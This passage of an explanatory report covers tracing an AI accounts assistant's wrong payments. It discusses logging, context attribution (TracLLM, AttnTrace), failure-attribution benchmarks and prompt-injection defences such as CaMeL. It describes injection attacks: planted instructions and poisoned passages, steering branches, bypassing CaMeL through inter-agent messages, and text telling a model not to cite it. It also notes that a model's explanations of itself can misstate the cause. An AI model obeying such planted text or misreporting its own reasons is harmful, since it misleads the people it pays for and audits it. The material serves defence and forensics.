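The whole system took a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. These figures also come from simulated work, though a small check on 38 real events from a coding agent showed a similar pattern.

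Sealing shows that the entries haven't changed since the recorder wrote them, but not that the log is complete. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. If the assistant can reach the bank by a route that bypasses the recorder, the payment leaves no entry, and the remaining entries still form an unbroken chain. The recorder also doesn't capture what happens inside an outside tool, so it would have missed the hidden copies that postmark-mcp sent. Once an intruder controls the computer that writes the log, new entries may be false from the start.

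Sealing a log does not reveal the cause either. A log that omits the model's context still omits it after sealing. If the log does include the "Supplier contacts" page, sealing protects the wrong account number on that page along with the rest of the record.

The prototype's more useful contribution to finding causes is its list of eight things to record for each action: what the model proposed, which rules the system checked, who approved it, what ran, what changed, which sources the model used, which versions of the software were running, and which agent had delegated the task. Recording these in separate fields also makes the log easier to search. In a simulated injection, a text search for rule checks returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned just that one. The researchers chose both the failures and the queries, so real investigations may benefit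 less.

### A minimum record for one action

The table adapts those eight items to the accounts assistant and adds what an investigator would need to close the gaps in the original logs.

| Field | Entry for Harlow's payment | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Run and step | Run 48213, step 4, with the run number in the payment reference | Which entries in other logs belong together |
| Time and previous hash | 3 June, 09:11:07, and the hash of step 3 | The order of events, and whether anyone has altered them |
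| User and agent | Maria, through the accounts assistant, which may pay up to €2,000 | Who asked, what acted and under what authority |
| Context | The exact text sent to the model, in order | What the model had to work from |
| Origin of each piece | "Supplier contacts", version of 2 June, last edited by a named colleague | Who could have written the account number |
| Model and settings | The exact model version and sampling settings | Whether a later test uses the same model |
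| Instructions and tools | Version of the system prompt, and hashes of the tool descriptions | Whether the rules or tools have changed since |
| Proposed call | The function and arguments as the model produced them | What the model chose |
| Checks and approvals | Payment limit passed, no check on the account, no human approval | Which safeguards ran |
| Executed call | The arguments as the application sent them | Whether software changed the request |
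| Result | PayBridge's full reply and the bank's reference number | What happened outside the company |

With this record, the investigator can search the context for the wrong account number and find it in the passage from "Supplier contacts". The origin field leads to the 2 June version and to the colleague, who remembers the mistake. The inquiry might take ten minutes.

The cause is this easy to trace because the model copied a distinctive string of digits. If the assistant had paid Harlow too early, several passages might have contributed, and the investigator would need methods to infer which ones mattered. Those methods also require the context, so a partial record that is enough to document a payment may not be enough to infer its cause.

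The record should include attempts that failed or that a rule blocked. If the assistant tried the correct account, received an error and then switched to the wrong one, an entry for only the successful payment would omit the failed attempt, which is the most informative step.

### Storage and secrets

Storage is a minor obstacle for an assistant like this one. At roughly four characters per token, a context of 6,214 tokens takes about 25 kilobytes. A thousand four-step requests a day would fill about 36 gigabytes a year, which fits on a cheap memory card.

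Saving every context in full for a coding agent run with 500 steps and an average context of 400,000 tokens takes about 800 megabytes. But most of each context repeats the one before it. If the software stores each piece once and lists the pieces each step used, the same run may need only a few megabytes.

Privacy is a harder problem because the context can contain salaries, bank details, passwords pasted into messages, and an email about a colleague's back injury. A full log copies all of this to a new place, where it may outlast the originals and have different readers. Someone who steals the log gets the material the assistant collected from every system it could reach. An engineer who isn't allowed to open the salary reviews might also find passages from them in the log.

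European data protection law limits companies to keeping only the personal data they need, which conflicts with keeping everything in case of an inquiry. Nian and colleagues suggest selective recording, redaction and encryption, but they haven't shown which of these would leave enough evidence for an audit. Redaction is especially awkward because a filter that blanks out account numbers to protect Harlow's bank details would also remove the one item the investigator needed.

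Fuller records can also create legal risks. Office 365 IT Pros reports a warning from the law firm Redgrave that if logs show Copilot opened certain files, the other side in a court case may demand those files as possible evidence, even if Copilot only accessed them briefly during a search.

Keeping the text for a limited time reduces these risks, but the limit has to be longer than it takes people to notice a problem. Harlow phoned after three weeks, but an annual audit might have found the payment after eleven months, and a log with a 180-day limit would have deleted the text by then. Microsoft applies that limit to its audit records for other companies' AI applications. A company could also keep the context longer for payments than for questions about the holiday calendar.

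### Hashes instead of text

A company can keep secrets out of its logs by storing only a hash of each passage. If the investigator later finds a copy of "Supplier contacts", they can compare hashes to check whether it is the same text that the model received. This works well for documents with a reliable version history.

If the document store had overwritten the page on 4 June without keeping the old version, the investigator could tell from the hash that the page had changed, but couldn't recover the text the model had received. The investigator also couldn't search the hashes for the wrong account number, or tell a corrected comma from a replaced account number, since either change produces a completely different hash.

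Hashes also protect short, predictable information less well than they appear to. If a field contains only the hash of someone's age, anyone can hash every age from 18 to 70 and see which of the 53 results matches. Mixing a key into the calculation prevents this, as long as the key stays secret.

As a compromise, Agent Flight Recorder keeps hashes and basic details, such as the tool's name and the time, in a sealed log. The full records can be stored elsewhere, encrypted with a separate key for each event. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys. But someone who obtains the key for a whole batch can open everything in it, so a court order could defeat this protection. If the company loses the encrypted store and has no other copy, the log proves only that the records once existed.

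For the accounts assistant, hashes would be enough for the company's own policies if it archives every version, but not for web pages, emails that staff may delete, or replies from PayBridge, because the company can't count on finding those again.

### What the law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, this requirement has been postponed to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for systems under Annex I, which covers products with their own EU safety rules. An assistant that pays suppliers probably falls outside both groups.

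Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logs to cover events relevant to identifying risks and major changes, to monitoring the system once it is on the market, and to oversight by the organisation using it. It doesn't say that these events include the system's inputs. It mentions input data only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, where it requires logging only the inputs that led to a match. It also doesn't set a period for keeping logs.

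Some readers interpret the general wording more broadly. aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, recommends logging each use of the model, partly to help identify inputs that cause unwanted behaviour. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, argues that even a log of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions is not enough when people and AI systems work together. It proposes also recording changes of authority, points at which a person exercised oversight, and who made the final decision. Regulators may not adopt these interpretations.

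Technical standards should eventually make the duty more specific. Two standards on AI logging, the international ISO/IEC 24970 and the European prEN 18229-1, reached late drafting stages in spring 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that neither was final in June.

VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) summarises what to log under an earlier draft of the international standard, including errors, retries, fallbacks, times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs. The draft prescribes no fixed format. The contents list in its German edition, DIN's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), includes a user's request and its result among the events that trigger a log entry. A log could include every request and still omit the "Supplier contacts" page. In the European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the only clause headed "Input data" is in the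 part on remote biometric identification.

The clearest call to keep inputs is in voluntary guidance from researchers, AI companies and government institutes, who met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on research priorities and principles for managing agents. Under the principle of auditability, authorised people must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions. The guidance recommends that developers log inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs, outcomes and the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions.

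Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately leave the model's reasoning out of their recorder. They argue that its form varies between models and versions, that it raises privacy and intellectual property problems, and that a model provider's contract may forbid storing it. The influence of retrieved information is even harder to log, because the application can't observe it. The application can record that "Supplier contacts" was in the context when the model chose the account number, but someone has to infer that the page influenced that choice.

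## Tracing an error back to its origin

Suppose the company now keeps complete records, and in July the assistant makes a different mistake. Harlow Paper emails an invoice for €1,900. The company pays suppliers after 30 days, but the assistant pays this invoice the same morning. The money goes to the right account, so the investigator has no strange string of digits to search for. According to the record, the context held 20 passages when the model requested the payment, and four of them favoured paying at once:

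- Harlow's email asks for payment on receipt.
- An outdated policy page tells staff to pay invoices as they arrive.
- A saved memory states that Maria prefers to pay Harlow Paper on receipt.
- The description of the payment tool, which PayBridge changed last week, recommends same-day payment.

The model may also have made the mistake without any help from these passages.

The investigator wants to know which text led to the payment, at which step the run went wrong, and who put the text there. The answers can involve different sessions and people. For example, the text might be the saved memory, the mistake might have occurred in the April session when the assistant saved it, and the claim might have come from someone at Harlow.

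### Removing one passage at a time

Context attribution means estimating which passages in the context caused a given output. The simplest method is to take a passage out and measure how much less likely the output becomes. If I is the request, T is the full set of passages and O is the recorded output, the score of passage Tᵢ is

sᵢ = p(O | I, T) − p(O | I, T without Tᵢ).

The software feeds the recorded output O back into the model and multiplies together the probabilities that the model assigns to each token, so it doesn't have to wait for the model to produce O again. Suppose the payment request has a probability of 0.90 with all 20 passages, 0.20 without the saved memory, and 0.89 without a page about recycling. Removing the memory lowers the probability by 0.70 and removing the recycling page lowers it by 0.01, so the memory is the most likely source of the request.

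This method, called leave-one-out, fails when two passages can each cause the error alone. Suppose the memory and the outdated policy are each enough to make the model pay immediately. If the software removes either one, the other still triggers the payment. The probability of payment stays at 1 both times, so both passages score 0, as if neither had any effect.

The software could instead keep one passage and remove all the others. That works here, but it fails when two passages act together. Suppose the request in Harlow's email is for "the usual arrangement", and the memory defines that as payment on receipt. Neither passage alone would cause an early payment, so each scores 0 on this test.

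Shapley values, which come from game theory, handle both cases. They measure how much a passage adds to every possible combination of the others and take a weighted average:

φ(Tᵢ) = Σ [ |R|! (n − |R| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(R with Tᵢ) − v(R) ].

The sum runs over every set R of passages that leaves out Tᵢ. Here n is the number of passages, and v(R) is the probability of the output when the context contains only R. Suppose there are two passages, the memory and the policy, and either one is enough to produce the output. Adding the memory raises the probability of the output by 1 if the context is empty and by 0 if it already contains the policy. Both cases have weight 1/2, so the memory's value is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2, and the policy's is the same.

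| Score of each passage | Either passage is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove only this passage | 0 | 1 |
| Keep only this passage | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The Shapley values are identical in the two columns, but the company has to correct both passages if either one alone can cause the error, and only one if the error requires both. The investigator can tell the cases apart by also running the simpler tests.

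Exact Shapley values are also slow to compute. Each of the 20 passages can be included or left out, which gives 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 subsets. At one second per subset, that would take about 12 days. In practice, software estimates the values by adding the passages in a few random orders and averaging each one's contribution, but even this is slow for a long context.

### TracLLM

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, reduce the work by scoring groups of passages before individual ones. Suppose there are 200 passages and the investigator wants the five that contributed most:

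1. The software splits the context into eight groups of 25 passages.
2. It scores each group as if it were a single passage.
3. It keeps the five groups with the highest scores and discards the rest.
4. It halves each remaining group, scores the halves and again keeps the best five.
5. It repeats this until each group is a single passage, which takes about six rounds of scoring.

When TracLLM estimates Shapley values, it averages only the highest 20% of each group's contributions, because a passage that has an effect only in combination with another contributes nothing in the orders where the other is added later. It also scores each group by removing it and by keeping only that group, then uses the highest of the three scores.

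Wang and colleagues prove that the search finds every responsible passage if any one of them is enough to cause the error or if all of them are needed. The proof assumes that the search uses exact Shapley values and looks for at least as many passages as are responsible. Real cases can fall outside both conditions. For example, the memory might be enough alone, while the email and the policy cause the error only together.

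The tests used the open model Llama-3.1-8B. In one set, the researchers inserted an instruction five times into documents that averaged between 10,614 and 18,409 words, and split the text into 100-word passages. In another, they used the false passages from PoisonedRAG, planting five for each question and retrieving 50 passages. They then used each method to identify the five passages most responsible for the wrong answer.

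### AttnTrace

Some of the same researchers later published a faster method, *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), which uses the model's attention weights. As a model processes each token, each attention head gives every earlier token a weight that controls how much it contributes to the calculation. The weights in each head add up to 1.

The software runs the context and the recorded output through the model, then averages the attention weights from the output's tokens to each token in the context. Most tokens in a passage carry little useful signal, so the software scores each passage by the mean of its five highest token averages.

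Two passages that could each cause the output may divide the attention between them, so both get lower scores. AttnTrace therefore repeats the calculation on 30 random selections, each containing 40% of the passages. Any two passages appear together in only about 16% of the selections, while exactly one of them appears in about 48%. A passage's final score is

αₜ = (1/30) × Σ eₜ(b),

where eₜ(b) is its attention score in selection b, or 0 if the selection leaves it out.

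The table gives the share of the five named passages that were planted and the average time per output on A100 GPUs. The first test used instructions injected into MuSiQue documents, and the second used false passages for HotpotQA questions.

| Method | Instructions found | Seconds | False passages found | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one passage | 17% | 192.1 | 27% | 27.1 |
| Keep one passage | 94% | 4.2 | 77% | 2.1 |
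| Shapley values, few random orders | 68% | 455.9 | 75% | 145.5 |
| TracLLM | 94% | 403.7 | 80% | 135.3 |
| AttnTrace | 99% | 21.7 | 95% | 8.1 |

Leave-one-out did badly for the reason in Maria's example, since the researchers had planted five texts that could each cause the error alone. This design also favored the second method, keeping one passage at a time, which matched TracLLM on the instructions in about a hundredth of the time. When Wang and colleagues instead planted two texts that worked only together, that method found 14% of the injected texts and TracLLM found 95%. AttnTrace did about as well as TracLLM on such pairs, and took 21 seconds instead of 389.

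A high attention weight doesn't prove that a passage caused the output, but the investigator can test this by deleting the identified passages and running the model again. The researchers did this with three planted instructions per document. The attack's success rate fell from 77% to 3% when they deleted the five passages TracLLM identified, and to 1% when they deleted the five AttnTrace identified.

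Wang and colleagues also tried to write injections that would mislead the model while drawing little of its attention. AttnTrace still ranked the planted text first every time the attack worked. This is encouraging, but the researchers designed the attack themselves, and other defences looked strong until outside teams attacked them.

### When another model does the tracing

The accounts assistant may run on a closed model, whose owner doesn't reveal its attention weights. Wang and colleagues handle this case by giving the context and the closed model's output to Llama-3.1-8B and tracing the output through that model. On the MuSiQue documents, this method found 92% of the passages containing instructions that had misled GPT-5, compared with 93% when Llama itself had produced the wrong answers. Deleting the passages it identified reduced the attack's success rate against GPT-5 from 60% to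 zero.

The method estimates what would have made Llama produce the output, which may differ from what made GPT-5 produce it. The difference hardly mattered in these tests because the planted text plainly stated the wrong answer, so almost any model would connect the two. The early payment is less clear because one model might give more weight to the policy and another to the memory, and Llama's attention can't show which one the original model relied on. It also can't show that the original model would have paid early without either.

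One version of TracLLM doesn't need another model. It runs the closed model on different parts of the context and measures how closely the wording of each answer matches the recorded output. With GPT-4o-mini, this found 90% of the planted passages. The method can miss a passage's influence, since a passage that raises the chance of an early payment from 10% to 40% may not change the wording of a given answer.

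An open model is therefore most useful for narrowing 20 passages to a few. The investigator can then remove those few from the context and run the closed model several times on each version of the context.

### When no passage is to blame

Both methods return as many passages as the investigator asks for, even if none of them caused the error. When Wang and colleagues planted only one instruction and had TracLLM return five passages, it found the instruction 93% of the time, but only 24% of the passages it returned had been planted.

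To check whether the mistake was the model's own, Wang and colleagues suggest calculating the probability of the output without any context. If the model would usually pay an invoice immediately without instructions to do otherwise, the four suspicious passages may have made little difference. For an agent, the investigator would have to keep the request and the tool definitions, because without them the model couldn't make the payment.

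The cause could also be a missing passage. If the search ranked the current 30-day policy just below the cut-off, the model never received it. Removing passages can't reveal this, because the policy was never in the context. The investigator has to add it and see whether the early payment becomes less likely.

### Finding the step that went wrong

Context attribution explains one output, but the assistant produced several outputs before it paid. Failure attribution looks for the step, or the agent, that caused a whole run to fail. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define this step by imagining a correction. Let Z(τ) be 1 if the run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the same run with the mistake at step t corrected. The mistake is decisive if

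Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0.

If several mistakes meet this condition, the rule selects the earliest. Suppose the assistant searched for the payment policy at step 2, with a query that returned the outdated page, and requested the payment at step 4. Either a better search or a better decision at step 4 would have prevented the early payment, so the rule selects step 2. This gives a single answer, but an engineer might reasonably care more about step 4, where a check could have stopped the payment whatever had gone wrong before.

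The definition also depends on what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues assume that the later steps are adjusted to be correct. Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Broke the System?*, instead let the same agents continue as before. If a run contains two separate mistakes that are each enough to ruin it, correcting one leaves the other in place, so no step is decisive by the second definition. The same problem arose with the two sufficient passages.

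### Who&When

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 failed runs. In 126 of them, software had assembled a team of agents for the task, and these runs had at most ten steps. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, a human-designed system of five agents, and some lasted 130 steps. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours deciding which agent and step had caused each failure.

The researchers then asked GPT-4o to find the same agent and step in three ways. It read the whole record at once, read one step at a time until it reported a mistake, or repeatedly picked which half of the record contained the mistake. The table shows its accuracy when it wasn't given the correct answer to the original task.

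| Method | Right agent, short runs | Right step, short runs | Right agent, long runs | Right step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Whole record | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| One step at a time | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Repeated halving | 30.1% | 16.6% | 36.2% | 6.9% |

On the short runs, all three methods were worse than guessing at finding the right step. Giving the methods the correct answer to the task helped, and raised the step-by-step method's accuracy to 25.5% on those runs. Averaged over both kinds of run, with and without the correct answer, the best method for finding the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for finding the step was right 14.2% of the time.

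Identifying the agent that caused an error is easier than identifying the step, partly because there are fewer agents than steps. If an agent acts ten times, a guess that lands on any of those ten steps still identifies the right agent. The agent-level figure is useless to the accounts department, which has only one assistant.

On the long runs, all three methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures overall, even though they were often wrong about individual runs. That result could help a developer decide which part of a system to improve, but it could not help an investigator explain one early payment.

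### Newer models and methods

Current models do much better than GPT-4o. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) tested several on part of Who&When.

| Model | Right agent, short runs | Right step, short runs | Right agent, long runs | Right step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
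| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |

The best of these models missed the decisive step in nearly half of the short runs and about 60% of the long ones. The percentages for the long runs are consistent with a test set of only 28 runs, so Opus 4.8 found the step in just one more run than Opus 5, a difference too small to be meaningful.

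Zheng and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to pick out the failing step from the internal activations of small open models. On the short runs, Qwen2.5-7B named the right step at most 14.3% of the time across three prompting methods, while the probe found it 47.6% of the time. On the long runs, the figures were 7.1% and 28.6%.

The researchers call this a "knows-but-won't-say gap". The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the probe was trained on runs with the failing step marked and the prompted model was not. Part of the probe's success may come from features that failing steps in this benchmark happen to share. But the researchers also improved the model's own answers by strengthening the connection between the attention heads that tended to focus on the failing step and those that produced the answer. This raised Qwen's step accuracy on the short runs to 30.2%.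 The method requires access to the model's internals, so a company couldn't use it with a closed model.

AgentLocate, which Xia and colleagues published in July 2026, uses several opinions. One model, the judge, proposes an agent and a step. Three evaluators, which are the same model with different instructions, review the run and return their own choices, each with a reason and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software adds up the confidence behind each choice:

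A(i, t) = sum of the confidence scores of all evaluators that chose agent i and step t.

The choice with the highest total wins. The researchers then fine-tune the judge on the evaluators' reasons and the winning choices, and the fine-tuned judge handles new failures alone. Compared with giving the model the whole record, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the short runs from 31.0% to 69.0% for the agent and from 19.0% to 38.1% for the step. GPT-4o's accuracy for the step rose from 11.9% to 31.0%. Three evaluators worked much better than one, but using five or seven brought no consistent improvement, possibly because evaluators built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes.

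The scores of 52.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 38.1% for AgentLocate do not establish which is better, and comparisons within each study are more reliable. Both figures come from short runs in Who&When, but AgentLocate's percentages fit a test set of 42 runs and those of Zheng and colleagues fit one of 63. Both teams also tested Qwen2.5-7B without special training, showing it one step at a time. It found the right agent in 7.1% of runs in one study and 30.2% in the other, so differences in how the teams selected runs, wrote prompts or processed the answers evidently matter a great deal. The long runs also differ, averaging 29 steps in the October study and about 50 in the full set that Xia and colleagues describe.

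### Why running it again may not settle it

An investigator can test whether a step was decisive by correcting it, running the system again and checking whether it succeeds. But the output varies between runs, so a few replays are weak evidence. Suppose the assistant pays early in 60% of runs with the original context and in 30% without the saved memory. In ten runs of each, the investigator would expect six early payments with the memory and three without it. A gap of at least three would also appear about a quarter of the time if the memory had no effect and the true rate were 45% in both versions. With a hundred runs of each, the difference would be clear.

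Even then, the result shows only how much the memory raises the risk of an early payment. The assistant also pays early in 30% of runs without the memory, so the memory may not have caused this payment.

Longer runs are harder to repeat. Xia and colleagues criticise AgenTracer, an earlier method based on replays, because changing one step often changes the later prompts, the tools' results and the way the agents work together. Two replays with the same correction may differ in many other ways. The investigator also can't send a hundred test payments through the real bank, so the replay needs a simulated bank that responds as PayBridge did in July.

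### Where an error starts and where it shows

The agents that AgentLocate and competing methods most often misidentified as the cause of a failure tended to work late in the run, for instance checking other agents' results. Xia and colleagues think this is because earlier mistakes first become visible at that stage. But these agents were also among the most common true causes, so a rule that shifted the blame to an earlier step would create new errors.

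One example from the benchmark shows how hard it can be to identify the decisive mistake. A user asked a team of agents to estimate the earnings from collecting bottles, using prices from Wikipedia. One agent repeatedly failed to find a price, so a second agent, whose job was to validate the work, used an assumed one. The second agent later said that someone should check Wikipedia again, but the run ended with the wrong answer. The benchmark labels the use of the assumed price as the decisive mistake. A reader could also argue for the failed search, which created the problem, or for ending the run after the warning.

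The experts who annotated Who&When had similar difficulties. They marked between 15% and 30% of their annotations as uncertain, and some disagreed about these cases until they had discussed them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that judging which mistake was most serious can be subjective. The benchmark still has one correct step per run, so a model that chooses another defensible step gets no credit. Some of the errors in the tables above may be disagreements of this kind, but counting them would require a record of every answer the experts considered reasonable.

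Errors that pass from one session to another need more than one round of tracing. If context attribution identifies the saved memory as the cause of Harlow's early payment, the investigator still has to find which text in the April session led the assistant to save it. That text might be a summary of an even earlier conversation. If each of three such inferences independently has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is 73% (0.9³).

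Methods for finding planted text don't help much with finding a faulty step. Xia and colleagues tried two such methods, RAGOrigin and RAGForensics, on the short runs in Who&When, and both found the right agent less than 34% of the time. An attack leaves a harmful passage to find, whereas an ordinary failure may build up from several small mistakes that each look reasonable.

### Asking the model

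The quickest method is to ask the assistant why it paid early. It might reply that Maria prefers to pay Harlow on receipt, which gives the investigator a specific passage to test. But the model generates this reply from whatever is in its context when the investigator asks, so the reply may not accurately describe how the model produced the payment request.

Wang and colleagues measured how well models identify the passages behind an answer. In the MuSiQue test, an average of 22% of the five passages Llama-3.1-8B cited were planted, compared with 74% for GPT-4o in similar cases. On one set of questions with PoisonedRAG's false passages, GPT-4o scored 88%, about as well as TracLLM. But its score fell to 50% when the researchers added a sentence to the planted passages asking the model not to cite them. An attacker who controls the planted passages may therefore also be able to influence which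 passages the model cites.

An explanation can also be plausible but incomplete. If the memory and the outdated policy were each enough to cause the early payment, the assistant might mention only the memory. The company would then delete the memory, and the policy would cause the next early payment. Rerunning the model on the recorded context without the memory would show that the explanation was incomplete, because the assistant would still pay early.

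### From cause to responsibility

Suppose the tests show that the saved memory caused the payment. The assistant wrote that memory, so identifying its writer doesn't show where the content came from. If the memory has a record of its source, the investigator can trace it to Harlow's email. The sender's name may still be false, or someone may have broken into a real employee's account. Attribution methods, which compare texts and calculate probabilities, cannot identify the person who sent the email.

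Knowing who wrote the text wouldn't settle who was at fault. Harlow's employee may have been trying to manipulate the assistant, or may simply have asked for prompt payment, as suppliers often do. The outdated policy was correct when a colleague wrote it. Other people made the error possible without writing any of the text. The developer let the assistant save claims from emails as Maria's preferences, and the company allowed payments without a check on the due date.

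The technical terms can make a causal finding sound like a finding of liability. Zhang and colleagues call the agent that acts at the decisive step the "failure-responsible agent", but they mean only that correcting its action would have saved the run. The agent is software, so it can't owe Harlow or the company anything. A Shapley value of 1/2 describes a passage's effect on a probability and doesn't make the passage's author liable for half of the loss. Liability depends on what each person or company had agreed to do, what they knew and what precautions they should have taken, and none of that is in the model's context.

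## Limiting what untrusted input can do

Training and filters make a model harder to fool, but attackers who adapt can often get past them. David C therefore advises designers to rely more on deterministic safeguards, ordinary code that restricts what the system can do whatever the model produces. In OWASP's announcement of its 2026 list, Steve Wilson tells companies to assume that AI will sometimes be fooled and to put enforceable controls on what it can access, decide and do.

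### Dropping privileges while reading

David C relays a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista on X that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person has. Harlow Paper can send the company an email, but it can't open other suppliers' invoices or make payments. An assistant with Harlow's email in its context shouldn't be able to do those things either. If the context also holds a message from a second supplier, the assistant should be able to do only what both suppliers can.

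Applied strictly, the rule stops the attack but also prevents the assistant from completing legitimate tasks. Maria wants it to read Harlow's invoice and then pay it, but after reading the invoice it can no longer make payments. The developer needs a way to pass the amount to the payment step without passing the rest of the email. In 2023 Willison proposed using one model to read outside text, with no access to tools, and a second model to operate the tools without ever seeing that text.

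### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, builds a complete system on this division. Suppose Maria again asks whether Harlow has billed the company for March and wants the invoice paid if it is in order.

1. A planning model receives Maria's request and the tool descriptions, but no emails or documents. It writes a short program for the whole task.
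2. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs the program. It stores the email in a variable, and the planning model never sees the contents.
3. When the program needs something from the email, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value.
4. The interpreter keeps track of where each value came from, and checks every tool call against the company's rules before making it.

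In simplified form, the program might look like this:

```python
email   = search_email("Harlow Paper invoice March")
billed  = quarantined_model("What amount is due?", email)
order   = find_order("Harlow Paper", "March")
account = supplier_register("Harlow Paper")
if billed == order.amount:
    pay_invoice("Harlow Paper", account, order.amount)
```

If Harlow's email contains an injection, the quarantined model may return a wrong amount. The injection can't add a second payment or change the recipient, because the planning model finished writing the program before anyone opened the email. Harlow can still influence which of the program's existing branches runs, because the amount in the email decides whether the condition in the fifth line holds. This is called branch steering.

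### Tests in 2026

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo that they adapted for teams of agents. A coordinating agent receives the user's request and passes parts of it to two to four specialists, such as an email agent and a calendar agent. Each of five models faced 949 attack cases. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

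| Model | Without CaMeL | With CaMeL in every agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

Two older models account for nearly all of the improvement. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any added defense, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating it as immune, because stronger attackers who adapted had some success against every leading model in a large competition. They ran CaMeL without any company rules, so the results reflect only the first three steps above.

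The few attacks that still worked all exploited the same gap between agents. Suppose the coordinating agent has the quarantined model summarise Harlow's email, and then tells the payment agent, "Deal with this summary: …". The payment agent treats the whole message as a request from its user, so its planning model reads Harlow's words as trusted instructions. The system is still open to injection even though each agent follows CaMeL correctly. Peters-Gill and colleagues closed the gap by making agents send outside data in a separate channel that the receiving planner can't read, and no attack succeeded after that.

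The defence also prevented much legitimate work. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks from another benchmark, AssetOpsBench, CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The separate channel lowered completion by a further 3.2 points on average.

Most of the failures happened because the planning model had to commit to a program before seeing any data. If Harlow's email says that the invoice is on a website, an ordinary agent can open the site, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if the program already provides for it. In other cases, when an agent couldn't find records for the requested dates, it sometimes returned records for nearby dates, and the program used them without detecting the mismatch.

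### Simpler designs

CaMeL is the most elaborate of the six designs that Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so each design intentionally limits the tasks an agent can do. The last column of the table applies the designs to the accounts department.

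| Design | What it forbids | What an attacker can still do | A task it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Little through outside text, which never reaches the model | Comparing an invoice with its order |
| Plan, then execute | Outside text can't change the list of tool calls | Change what goes into a call, such as the wording of an email | Doing whatever a supplier's email turns out to require |
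| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get a wrong answer about the attacker's own document | Explaining how two contracts contradict each other |
| Dual LLM | The model with tools never sees outside text | Corrupt the text that the other model produces | Changing the plan because of a detail in an email |
| Code, then execute (CaMeL) | Outside text can't add steps to the program | Corrupt values, or select among existing branches | Taking a step that nobody foresaw |
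| Context minimisation | The application removes the user's message before the model writes its answer | Influence the first step, such as a database search | Answering in a style that the user asked for |

Map-reduce suits a job such as collecting this month's invoices for the accounts department. A separate model classifies each file only as an invoice or not, so the most an attacker can do with a hostile file is get it included, which they could also do by sending an invoice.

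The last design protects against a hostile user. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a customer tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount. The chatbot turns the request into a database search, and the application then deletes the customer's message, so the chatbot writes its quote from the search results alone.

### Labels that follow the data

The fourth step of CaMeL, checking where values came from, is a form of information-flow control. This technique dates from the 1970s and works by attaching labels to data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, start from two labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted. When software makes a value z out of x and y, the label of z is

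ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y),

where ⊔ selects the less trusted of the two, so T ⊔ U = U.

Suppose Harlow's email announces a new account number. The assistant could use that number or the one in the company's register.

| Value | Source | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "Harlow Paper" | Maria's request | T |
| Amount | The company's order records | T |
| Account number A | The company's supplier register | T |
| Account number B | Harlow's email | U |

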